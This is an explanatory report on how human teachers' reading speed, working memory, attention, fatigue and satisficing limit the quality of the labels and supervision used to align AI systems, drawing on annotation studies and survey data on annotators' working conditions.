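# Cognitive limits of human teachers in value alignment

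## What does a person do when teaching a machine what people value?

Value alignment is the task of making a machine's behaviour accord with what people want and would endorse on reflection. Nobody has managed to write those wants down as a formula, so developers rely on people to teach the machine. A person may perform a task for the machine to copy, rate what it did, choose between two of its answers, or stop it before it acts. A *teacher* is any person whose demonstrations, judgements, corrections or approvals train or supervise a machine. An *annotator* is a teacher who labels data for pay. The *learner* is the machine, or the training procedure, that draws conclusions from the teacher's signals. Teachers get tired, forget things and read only at human speed, and the learner has access only to what they typed, clicked or did.

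### From one label to a machine's behaviour

Chatbots learn mostly from *comparisons*. In a comparison, a person sees two outputs and judges which is better, and that judgment is called a *label*. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one labeling operation in unusual detail. The team, at the chip maker NVIDIA, released about 40,000 comparisons along with the instructions used to produce them.

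The annotator sees a conversation and two candidate replies to its last message, each from a different language model. She first decides whether to skip the task. There are many grounds for skipping, including personal data, a request for medical advice, or code she would need programming skills to judge. Otherwise, she rates each reply from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and justifies each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. After rating both replies, she chooses between them on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and explains her choice in a sentence or two. She may search the web but may not consult an AI system. The conversation averages about 2,600 characters and each reply about 1,700, so she typically reads roughly a thousand words before she starts checking anything.

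Three to five people judge every pair. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that are closest together, discard the pair if even those differ by more than two points, and average the rest. They use the resulting labels to train a *reward model*, which gives any output a score. Their reward model is an existing language model, Meta's Llama 3.3, with an extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a reply into a single number.

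What connects these numbers to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one option depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two replies. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability that a person picks A is 1/1.37, or about 73 per cent, since exp(−1) is about 0.37. Equal scores give 50 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible, so if teachers picked A in 73 of 100 such comparisons, a gap of about one point fits best. Only the gap matters, because adding ten to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged. Much of the annotator's care may also be lost at this step. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that projects which ask for a finely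 graded preference often reduce it to a bare "A" or "B" before training.

The reward model then stands in for the annotator. The chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, describe this process as a cycle, since the changed chatbot produces new behaviour for people to label. The effect of this training can be large. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 against a reward model built from their English labels, its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. With labels from their multilingual set, the same starting model reached only 69.8. The two sets differ in languages, prompts and the firm that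 managed the annotators, so the gap can't be attributed to the annotators alone, but it does show how much the chatbot's final behaviour depends on the labels used.

### The forms of teaching

Comparison became popular fairly recently. The older and most direct method is demonstration, in which a person does the task and the learner copies. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small drone that learned to follow forest trails from images taken by cameras mounted on a hiker, each paired with the direction in which the hiker walked. Some methods copy the actions themselves. Others, called inverse reinforcement learning, try to infer the demonstrator's goal and then pursue it. Both require a person who can do the task well, which for a chatbot means writing the ideal answer from scratch.

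Giving praise and blame takes less skill. The person watches the learner act and signals approval or disapproval as it goes. Zhang and colleagues compare such a teacher to a sports coach, who can help an athlete without being able to match them. But the teacher has to watch continuously and react at once, because the signal applies to whatever the learner has just done. Giving numerical scores is harder still. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, people find it difficult to score each action consistently, and training needs far more scores than anyone could supply.

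A teacher who gives corrections tells the learner what it should have done instead. This addresses a known weakness of demonstration, which is that a machine trained to copy drifts into situations its teacher never got into and so never showed it how to leave. In a procedure called DAgger, the learner acts, the teacher supplies the right action for the situations that came up, and the learner is retrained with these examples added to the earlier ones. The teacher therefore has to make sense of situations the learner created. Even so, people seem to prefer this to grading. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Bignold and co-workers in which teachers who gave instructions offered more feedback per episode, and kept at it longer, than teachers who only evaluated.

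The case for having teachers compare answers is that, according to Lambert, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Few would dispute this for short answers. But the teacher has to keep both answers in mind at once, and her judgment is only relative. When both contain errors, she picks the less faulty one, and the label alone doesn't record that neither was acceptable.

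An annotator who writes a critique to explain a rating has to find the fault, name it and say why it matters. This takes longer than just making a choice, but it gives the learner more information. Finally, a person may approve or refuse the actions of an agent, software that carries out a task by itself, such as running commands or sending messages, and pauses for permission. The teacher judges the action before it happens, so she needs to know what it would do, what the agent has already done and whether the two fit together. The request may well arrive while she is busy with something else.

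### What a label is supposed to measure

Training on labels relies on the assumption that each label is the teacher's *considered judgement*, the verdict she would give after taking in everything relevant, plus some harmless noise. Practitioners seldom state this assumption.

The Bradley–Terry model defines exactly which errors by the teacher are harmless. Suppose the teacher perceives the value of each answer with a random error and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the teacher's choices follow the formula above exactly. These errors have the same spread on every question and favour neither answer, so enough labels reveal the true difference in value. Errors that grow with the length of the text, or that favour whichever reply comes first, lack these properties, and the fitted scores then reflect something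 besides value.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, measured how consistent people's labels are. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and favoured the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that a person picks her usual answer with probability p on each occasion, she agrees with herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 0.68 then corresponds to p = 0.8, so about one label in five would go against the teacher's usual opinion.

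This is a rough estimate, based on ten people and 75 comparisons. It also doesn't refute the assumption, since the Bradley–Terry model predicts frequent reversals when two answers are close in value, and the study did find that the slight preferences were the unreliable ones. A bigger problem is that repeating a comparison cannot detect a constant error. If a teacher skims both times and picks the answer with the tidier layout, her choices will match.

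Agreement between annotators also doesn't show whether they relied on a shortcut, since annotators who share one will agree with each other. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for their data (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect). They attribute part of this agreement to having removed outlying scores and contested pairs, so the figure describes only the labels they kept.

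Considered judgement also depends on what the teacher was told to consider. Wang and colleagues told the programmers who labelled their data to weigh comments and coding style along with correctness. A reward model trained on those labels alone then picked the right solution in only 54.8 per cent of the coding problems in JudgeBench, where only correctness counts. Wang and colleagues suspect that this mismatch explains the result, which would mean the programmers had followed their instructions.

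### Four ways for it to fail

A label can differ from the teacher's considered judgement because she had too little capacity for the task as it was presented to her. This report uses "cognitive limits" to mean failures of this kind. The teacher knows enough and means well, and she would have chosen correctly if she had been rested and had ten more minutes. But she may not have read to the end, may have forgotten the first answer by the time she finished the second, or may have settled for a choice that was good enough to move on, which survey researchers call *satisficing*.

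Rest can help a tired person judge better, but it doesn't help someone who lacks the necessary knowledge, such as a person judging a Python program who cannot read Python. Projects deal with this by choosing people who have the knowledge or by letting people skip questions. Wang and colleagues, for example, required a relevant degree for science questions. Contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini had instructions to skip any prompt for which they lacked "critical expertise", though Android Authority, relaying a report by TechCrunch, questioned whether Google still followed this rule.

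Two people may also read and understand everything and still want different things from a machine because their values differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gathered preferences from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and guided them towards conversations that touched on their values. When annotators' values lead them to different labels, neither label is an error, and giving them more time would not resolve the disagreement.

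The remaining case is bad faith, in which the teacher is not trying to report a judgement. She may click at random to collect the fee, or give false answers to influence what the machine learns.

In principle, one can tell these failures apart by asking what would fix the label. Rest, more time and a shorter text would fix a failure of capacity but do little for the other three. In practice, the failures look alike in the data. Wang and colleagues discard heavily contested pairs because either the task was too subjective or annotators missed something important, so two different failures get the same remedy. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) uses a cleverer filter. Annotators decided whether an assistant should answer directly or look the information up again, for three different lengths of time since the earlier exchange. Information only gets staler, so an annotator who wants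 a new lookup after a short gap but not after a long one has contradicted herself. The researchers rejected any survey of 20 conversations with more than two such contradictions, and paid nothing for it. This rule catches people who click at random, but it would also catch an honest worker who had lost track by the fifteenth conversation.

### Who the teachers are

Outsiders know little about the people who do this work. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its human preference data and a full account of how its makers collected them. He also says that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the judging for the latest systems people do and how much other AI systems do. The public information about these workers comes from appendices to research papers, journalists and workers' organisations.

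AI companies hire most paid teachers as contract annotators through vendors. Lambert describes a small contract as about $500,000, with data arriving weekly over six weeks. The fullest account of the American workforce is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers conducted between April and July 2025 by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet employees, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The workers' median wage was $15 an hour. Of those given an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 per cent of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The organisers recruited through union members and social media and have an interest in the outcome, so the percentages may not hold for the trade as a whole. Lack of time directly affects a worker's capacity and lack of training affects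 their knowledge, and the same worker can have both problems.

The time people have for each judgement varies a good deal. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, citing Bloomberg, reported that people assessing Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes per response. The human evaluation in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) allowed two minutes per response, on the grounds that real users also judge quickly. The 29 graduates who labelled data for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes, and could use any tools they liked to check facts. Some annotators are paid by the task. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* paid about $4 per survey, each covering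 20 conversations at three time gaps, or roughly seven cents a judgement.

Domain experts earn far more than the average AI trainer. Dagens PS's Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* quotes figures from Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI laboratories. By Mercor's figures, pay averages $111 an hour on its own platform and $31 for AI trainers across the industry, while doctors earn $110 to $250. Lawyers whom the vendor Snorkel AI recruited for *JudgmentBench* (2026) typically received $100 to $150 an hour.

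Expertise prevents mistakes that come from not knowing the subject, but it may not increase a person's capacity for the work. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes a school social worker in Florida who logs in to Mercor on many evenings after a full day's work, and a hospital doctor who works night shifts for 50 to 60 hours a week and does about ten hours of Mercor work on her days off. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist under the pseudonym Victoria says the client on her project sharply cut the time allowed per task, after which work that ran over went unpaid. These are individual stories, but in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 37 per cent of data workers had one additional job and 18 per cent had two or more.

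Ordinary users make up the third group. Chat services sometimes show two answers and ask which one the user prefers, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer, and image generators record which of several pictures a person picks. Depending on the company, these choices may train the next model or only help evaluate the current one. Lambert reproduces a comparison ChatGPT showed him in which the two answers had almost the same content. Users asked to make such choices have no guidelines to follow and no pay to lose, and they probably came to the service for something else.

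## How much can one person read, remember and watch?

Almost every way of teaching a chatbot starts with reading, and people read slowly. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Education Progress puts most adults between 175 and 300.

At the average speed, a teacher needs three minutes and 22 seconds to read two 400-word answers once, before checking any facts or deciding which is better. The NVIDIA annotators typically had about a thousand words to read, which takes over four minutes at that speed. Someone rating Bard with three minutes per response could read about 700 words but would have no time left to check them. A 100,000-word log of an agent's work takes seven hours to read at the average speed, and between five and a half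 and nine and a half hours across the usual range. These speeds are for ordinary prose, and code or raw system output probably takes longer.

The learner gets very little in return. Information theory measures an answer in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the learner expects the teacher to pick answer A with probability p, the label gives it on average

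H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is never more than one, and it is lower when the learner could already guess the result. If the reward model puts A one point ahead, so that p is 0.73, the label is worth 0.84 bits. Inconsistent teachers lower the value further. If one label in five goes against the teacher's usual opinion, as the small repeat test suggested, a label on an evenly balanced question conveys only 1 − H(0.2), or about 0.28 bits, about what she usually thinks.

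### Ten bits per second

People can express far more than that in three minutes. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements from most of the past century and concluded that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits per second. They base this rate on how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. How hard a typist hits a key doesn't count, because the text comes out the same.

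A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. To check that finger speed wasn't what limited this rate, Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Rates in memory contests are similar. The record for memorising binary digits is about 5 bits per second, and a champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds reached about 18.

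Many of these people are record holders. The New York Times (2024) reported that volunteers in the typing study Zheng and Meister used averaged 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second by the same arithmetic. But Zheng and Meister's table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and speech at 39. The result also depends on how the information is measured. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites the same 39 bits for speech measured by its sounds, but about 13 when others measured it by its words. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

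Critics have mostly objected to how broadly Zheng and Meister apply the limit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises a published comment by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought and leaves out the unconscious control of movement, where most of the body's information flows. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) had already questioned whether the human information rate is constant, because the evidence came from simple choices between a few options. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) adds that all these measurements come from behaviour, so they can't rule out faster thought that is never expressed in speech or movement.

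The objection about movement matters much more when people teach by demonstration than when they read two answers and pick one. A person who shows a robot how to pour water conveys skill she could never put into words.

If 10 bits per second is roughly right, the teacher could supply information about two thousand times faster than one bit every 202 seconds, so labels carry so little mainly because of the form of the question. The six-point scale that NVIDIA used raises the maximum to 2.6 bits per label. A 250-word critique contains about 1,250 bits by the arithmetic used for the typist, although much of that goes into phrasing rather than the verdict. Better questions can therefore recover some of the information that a bare choice leaves out, but they can't make the teacher read faster or let her read both answers at once. Zheng and Meister stress that deliberate thought proceeds one strand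 at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves in sequence.

### Holding two answers in mind

A teacher comparing two answers has to remember the first while she reads the second. This relies on *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can keep active and use at any moment. George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* made its limit famous. Miller observed that people can repeat back about seven items, and that they can sort a stimulus such as a tone into only about six or seven categories (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024, *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*). A teacher who scores answers out of 100 may therefore be able to tell only a handful of levels apart.

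Miller counted in *chunks*, items that a person treats as a unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but four familiar groups. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that people normally hold about four chunks once they can no longer rehearse or regroup the material. A common test shows a person N coloured squares for a fraction of a second, then shows them again and asks whether one particular square has changed. Cowan estimates the number she held, k, as

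k = N × (hit rate + correct-rejection rate − 1)

The hit rate is how often a viewer reports a change when there is one, and the correct-rejection rate is how often she reports no change when there is none. If she holds k of the N squares in memory, she knows the answer k/N of the time and otherwise guesses. Guessing "changed" more often raises the hit rate by as much as it lowers the correct-rejection rate, so the effect cancels out when the two rates are added. Someone who sees eight squares, catches 80 per cent of changes and correctly rejects 70 per cent has a k of 8 × (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 4.

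Four chunks is still the most widely cited estimate of how much people can hold in mind at once, but researchers dispute it. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people who couldn't rehearse silently recalled about three chunks, however long the list. Other laboratories report six or seven, and some researchers doubt that memory has a fixed number of slots. Capacity also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of about eight for digits but only one or two for drawings of shaded cubes.

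Morra and colleagues tried to reconcile the estimates by giving people both the squares test and a test from the rival school. In the second test, participants learn to press a different key for each of nine visual features, then respond to figures that combine several of them. This test gave a capacity one unit higher. The researchers conclude that both tests measure the same capacity, but that carrying out the procedure in the squares test uses one unit of it. If that holds for annotation, a teacher who has to keep a set of instructions in mind has less capacity left for the answers.

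A teacher can remember more than four sentences, because readers understand prose by fitting it to what they already know. But they quickly forget the exact wording. Xie and Alanwar cite the psychologists Christiansen and Chater, who argue that people must compress language as it arrives because their memory of the raw signal disappears almost at once. When the teacher finishes the second answer, she is therefore comparing a text she has just read with her mental summary of the first. That summary may leave out a contradiction between a figure near the start of the first answer and one near its end. She can usually scroll back up and find it by rereading, but that takes time.

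### The cost of switching

Teachers also lose time and accuracy when they move between tasks. Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell measured this effect in *Costs of a Predictable Switch between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995). Their participants saw a letter and a digit together and classified the letter twice, then the digit twice, and so on. They responded roughly a fifth of a second more slowly just after a switch, and some of the delay remained even when they knew the switch was coming and had a second to prepare. Many laboratories have since found the same effect. Psychologists still debate whether it comes from setting up the new task or from interference from the old one.

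In a comparison that takes minutes, losing one's place matters more than a delay of a fifth of a second. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) describes an experiment in which people carried out a fixed sequence of steps and were sometimes interrupted with a different task. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. The steps were artificial, but someone who keeps stopping her own work to approve an agent's actions has a similar problem, because she has to remember where both she and the agent were.

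### Watching for something rare

Some teaching involves long stretches in which nothing needs correcting. In 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen watching radar screens missed German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his test. For two hours, observers watched a pointer move round a plain white background in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

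Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the *vigilance decrement*, and *The Sustained Attention Paradox* ranks it among the most robust findings in attention research. But the smooth curve is an average. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow it closely and that some studies find no decline.

It is also less clear than it looks what declines. A watcher may become worse at seeing the signal, or she may see it just as well but want more evidence before she reports it. *Beyond detection rate* argues that researchers who count only detections can't separate the two. Signal detection theory does so by also counting false alarms:

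d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here d′ is sensitivity, and z converts a probability into a distance along a bell curve. Suppose a watcher starts by catching 80 per cent of faults and raising false alarms on 10 per cent of harmless events. An hour later she catches 60 per cent of faults and raises false alarms on 3 per cent of harmless events. She misses twice as many faults, but d′ is about 2.1 both times, so she has become more reluctant to object rather than less sensitive. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one study of the decrement found lower sensitivity, more caution and more lapses of attention, while later studies using the same method found that only caution and lapses were reliable predictors. If caution is the main cause, telling the watcher to report doubtful cases could help as much as a rest.

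Researchers disagree about how far the laboratory result applies outside the laboratory. The psychologist Hancock argues that experimenters cause the decline in performance themselves by forcing people to watch something dull. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, citing similar declines in drivers of automated cars and in military surveillance. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that experts reading mammograms mostly got better as they went on. Its explanation is that the experts wanted to find the disease and could look for as long as they needed, because a tumour, unlike a blip on a radar screen, stays where it is.

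An annotator comparing two written answers is in much the same position as the radiologist, if her employer lets her set the pace. A person watching an agent act in real time is more like the radar operator, especially if the agent rarely does anything wrong. The radar results are therefore weak evidence that labelling gets worse and better evidence that live supervision does.

### Why people tire

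*Fatigue* here means a decline in performance, or in willingness to make an effort, caused by time spent on a task. The traditional explanation is that attention draws on a limited resource, which demanding work uses up faster than the mind can replace it. Hemmerich and colleagues call this the predominant account of the vigilance decrement in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*. They cite in its favour studies in which harder tasks produced steeper declines and lack of sleep made the declines worse.

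Yet performance can also decline on easy tasks, and making a dull task more varied sometimes improves it, which is hard to explain if effort just uses up a limited supply of capacity. The rival *opportunity-cost* model holds that capacity stays constant while the reasons for using it change. In this model, people continually weigh the benefit of carrying on against what else they could be doing, mostly without noticing, and they feel the growing appeal of the alternatives as effort. An annotator on her two-hundredth comparison could still read carefully, but it would seem less worthwhile to her than it did earlier.

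The two theories imply different remedies. If a resource has run out, only rest should help, but if priorities have changed, a bonus or a more interesting task should help too. Hemmerich and colleagues report that breaks help and that rewards help briefly. Both theories can explain this, because a depletion theorist can reply that the reward made people draw on a reserve. One proposal identifies that reserve as glycogen, a form of sugar stored in the brain, but Hemmerich and colleagues say researchers have yet to show that glycogen plays a causal role.

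A more ambitious version of the resource theory, called *ego depletion*, has fared badly. It claims that all self-control draws on one store, so resisting a temptation leaves a person with less self-control for the next task, even an unrelated one. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues introduced it in *Ego Depletion* (1998). In their experiment, students who had to eat radishes and leave fresh chocolate biscuits alone gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, while students who ate the chocolate lasted about nineteen. A 2010 meta-analysis by Hagger and co-workers estimated the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Hagger then led a replication in 23 laboratories with over 2,000 participants, published in 2016, which found an effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

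Defenders replied that the tiring task had been badly chosen. Kathleen Vohs, who had done much of the earlier work, led another attempt in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants. In 2021 her team reported an effect of 0.06, again too small to distinguish from zero. Claims that a few minutes of self-control spoil later judgement therefore have little support. These experiments used short tasks and then measured performance on a different one, so they provide little evidence about a person who has done the same work for six hours.

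The best-known example of tired judgement from outside the laboratory is also doubtful. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole. Prisoners won about 65 per cent of cases at the start of a session and almost none at its end, and the rate recovered after the judges had eaten. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard soon pointed out that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger's team replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that scheduling could produce much of it. Favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break will leave mostly refusals for the end of the session. The study can't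 show how much hunger or fatigue contributed, so it is poor evidence that annotators need meal breaks.

### Good enough

A person can also give a careless answer when she isn't tired, because she may be satisficing. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, introduced this idea in the 1950s. He argued that people who can't examine every option stop at the first one that meets their needs. This is often sensible, since searching takes time and effort.

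Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing to questionnaires in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991). To answer a question well, a respondent has to understand it, search her memory, form a judgement from what she finds and match that judgement to one of the options. In weak satisficing she does all of this, but less thoroughly, and may take the first acceptable option on a printed list. In strong satisficing she skips the memory search and the judgement and picks something that looks reasonable, such as the same rating for every item. Krosnick predicted that both would become more common as questions get harder and as respondents have less ability or motivation.

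Survey researchers have used the theory widely, but they usually have to infer satisficing from the answers, which is risky because someone who gives ten items a 4 may have thought about each of them. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that reverse the order of the options for half the respondents. If an option gains support merely because it moved to the top, its position must have influenced some people.

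Teachers can easily satisfice when they compare a chatbot's answers. A teacher reads the first answer, finds nothing wrong with it, skims the second and chooses the first. Collecting more labels won't average out this error. Requiring a written justification, as NVIDIA did, makes it harder to skip the judgement entirely, although she can still choose an answer and then find reasons for it. Paying by the task encourages satisficing. One project paid seven cents a judgement, so an annotator who reread the answers would spend several more minutes for no extra pay.

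## Does teaching get worse as the teacher tires?

If tiredness makes teachers worse, long annotation projects should show it, since they record the same people doing the same work for weeks or months. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and found almost no decline. But *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students as they labelled 3,565 tweets and found that their agreement fell by about a third.

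### Nine million annotations

The Mechanical Turk workers did one of three jobs for about $6 an hour: describing parts of a picture in short phrases, writing questions and answers about a picture, or checking whether someone else's question and answer were right. Hata and colleagues studied workers who had completed at least 100 tasks of one kind, or roughly five to seven hours of work. They counted a description or an answer as correct if a majority of other workers accepted it, and a check as correct if it matched the majority. The researchers reviewed 1,000 of these majority verdicts by hand and agreed with 98.2 per cent of them.

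Average accuracy among people who wrote descriptions fell from 97.9 per cent at the start to 96.6 at the end. Their error rate rose by more than half, but Hata and colleagues didn't find the drop in accuracy significant. Accuracy on questions and answers fell from 88.4 to 87.5 per cent, while accuracy on checks rose from 88.1 to 89.0 and the time per check fell from 4.5 seconds to 3.4. Differences between workers mattered more. A worker's average accuracy on her first five tasks predicted her accuracy at the end of her time on the job with a typical error of 3.4 percentage points, half the error from assuming that she would do as well as everyone else.

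Checking accuracy can miss a loss of effort, because a lazy description may still be true. Hata and colleagues therefore also measured how varied people's phrasing was, and found that it became slightly more repetitive over time. About 7 per cent of those writing descriptions and 2 per cent of those writing questions were clearly satisficing, using stock sentences that would fit almost any picture. The same loss of effort would be harder to spot in someone who only picks answer A or B, because there is no phrasing to examine.

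A bigger problem is that these workers could stop whenever they liked. Hata and colleagues suggest that crowd workers may take a break or leave when they feel tired, unlike US Air Force personnel on long compulsory shifts, whose mental performance kept getting worse. In that case the records mostly cover work people did while still fresh. If accuracy fell steadily from 90 to 80 per cent over four hours but everyone stopped after one hour, no recorded accuracy would fall below 87.5 per cent. The 100-task minimum also excludes anyone who found the work exhausting and soon gave up.

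An experiment by the same team shows how readily workers leave. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to groups that had to score either 96 or 70 per cent on hidden test questions to have their work accepted, and showed only some of them their scores. Average accuracy was between 93 and 95 per cent in every group, so people who needed only 70 per cent still worked carefully. But of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96 per cent, 200 stopped working once their score fell below it.

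The main analysis also can't detect tiredness that goes away overnight. Hata and colleagues placed each annotation by how far the worker had got through all the tasks she would ever do, which could take months. Workers started and finished their sessions at different points on that scale, so daily declines and overnight recoveries would largely average out. The data is good evidence that months of repetitive work don't wear willing annotators down, but poor evidence about the sixth hour of a contractor's shift, especially if she is comparing long answers that take minutes to read rather than making four-second checks.

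### Three students and 3,565 tweets

The students in the 2026 study all stayed to the end. They were undergraduates and native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, and they labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they worked through seven batches of 500. Abdulmumin and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that assumes people guessing at random would use every label equally often:

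κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is how often two students chose the same label, and k is the number of labels. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this means two students agreed on about 94 per cent of tweets at the start and 68 per cent at the end.

Two of the students also began to give longer runs of the same label, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. The average run was 1.4 to 1.5 labels in training and 1.7 to 1.9 by the last two batches. But careful work produces runs too. If tweets arrive in random order and a share pᵢ of them deserves label i, the average run should be about

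1 / (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

labels long. Three equally common labels give 1.5. A batch with 50 per cent neutral tweets, 45 per cent negative and 5 per cent positive gives 1.8. The longer runs could therefore mean only that later batches contained fewer positive tweets. Shuffling each student's labels within a batch, and checking whether the real runs were longer than the shuffled ones, would settle the matter.

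Some other explanations fit less well. The students did get faster, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. Harder tweets don't seem to be the cause either, since agreement was nearly the same for short and long ones. What predicted agreement best was the time between the first student's label on a tweet and the last student's:

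| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

This gap averaged less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. Abdulmumin and colleagues think the university calendar is partly responsible for the fall in agreement, because the steepest drop came in the fifth batch, when tests and assignment deadlines piled up. Time on the project, exam pressure and the gaps between labels all increased together, so it is hard to tell which lowered agreement. Fatigue may also have caused the gaps, if students who were tired of the task kept putting it off.

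The near-simultaneous labels may also not have been independent. Abdulmumin and colleagues state that the students worked separately and couldn't see one another's labels. But when people work separately, small differences in speed soon add up. If one student takes 15 seconds per tweet and another takes 16, they are a minute apart after 60 tweets. Yet all three students labelled a quarter of the tweets within a minute of one another, and only 120 tweets between a minute and an hour apart. Agreement also dropped sharply once the gap exceeded a minute and then stayed level for gaps of up to a day, whereas changes in mood or energy would presumably lower it more gradually. Perhaps the students sometimes sat together and discussed the tweets. This is a guess, but the researchers have released the timestamps, so others can investigate.

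If the guess is right, most of the decline could disappear. This version of kappa can be averaged across tweets, and it comes to about 0.68 for the whole project without the 901 tweets labelled almost simultaneously. A batch would score 0.92 if the students labelled two thirds of it within a minute of one another and had a kappa of 0.80 on the rest. A batch they labelled entirely more than a day apart would score 0.65, close to the scores of the last few batches. The scores might then have fallen mainly because the students stopped working at the same time, with very little change in their judgement.

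Abdulmumin and colleagues mention that agreement also fell from batch to batch in NaijaSenti, an earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets. The NaijaSenti team didn't investigate the cause. So the pattern may be common, but neither project shows that fatigue causes it.

### What else changes during a session

Annotators improve with practice, and this can hide fatigue. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites several studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. Annotators in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) became faster as they labelled more images, and their accuracy tended to rise, though mainly on one type of image. If practice improves a person's work as quickly as tiredness damages it, her accuracy will stay constant. Researchers also sometimes discard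 the data that could reveal fatigue. Räbiger and colleagues ignored the later labels from the people who had labelled the most tweets, to keep fatigue out of their results.

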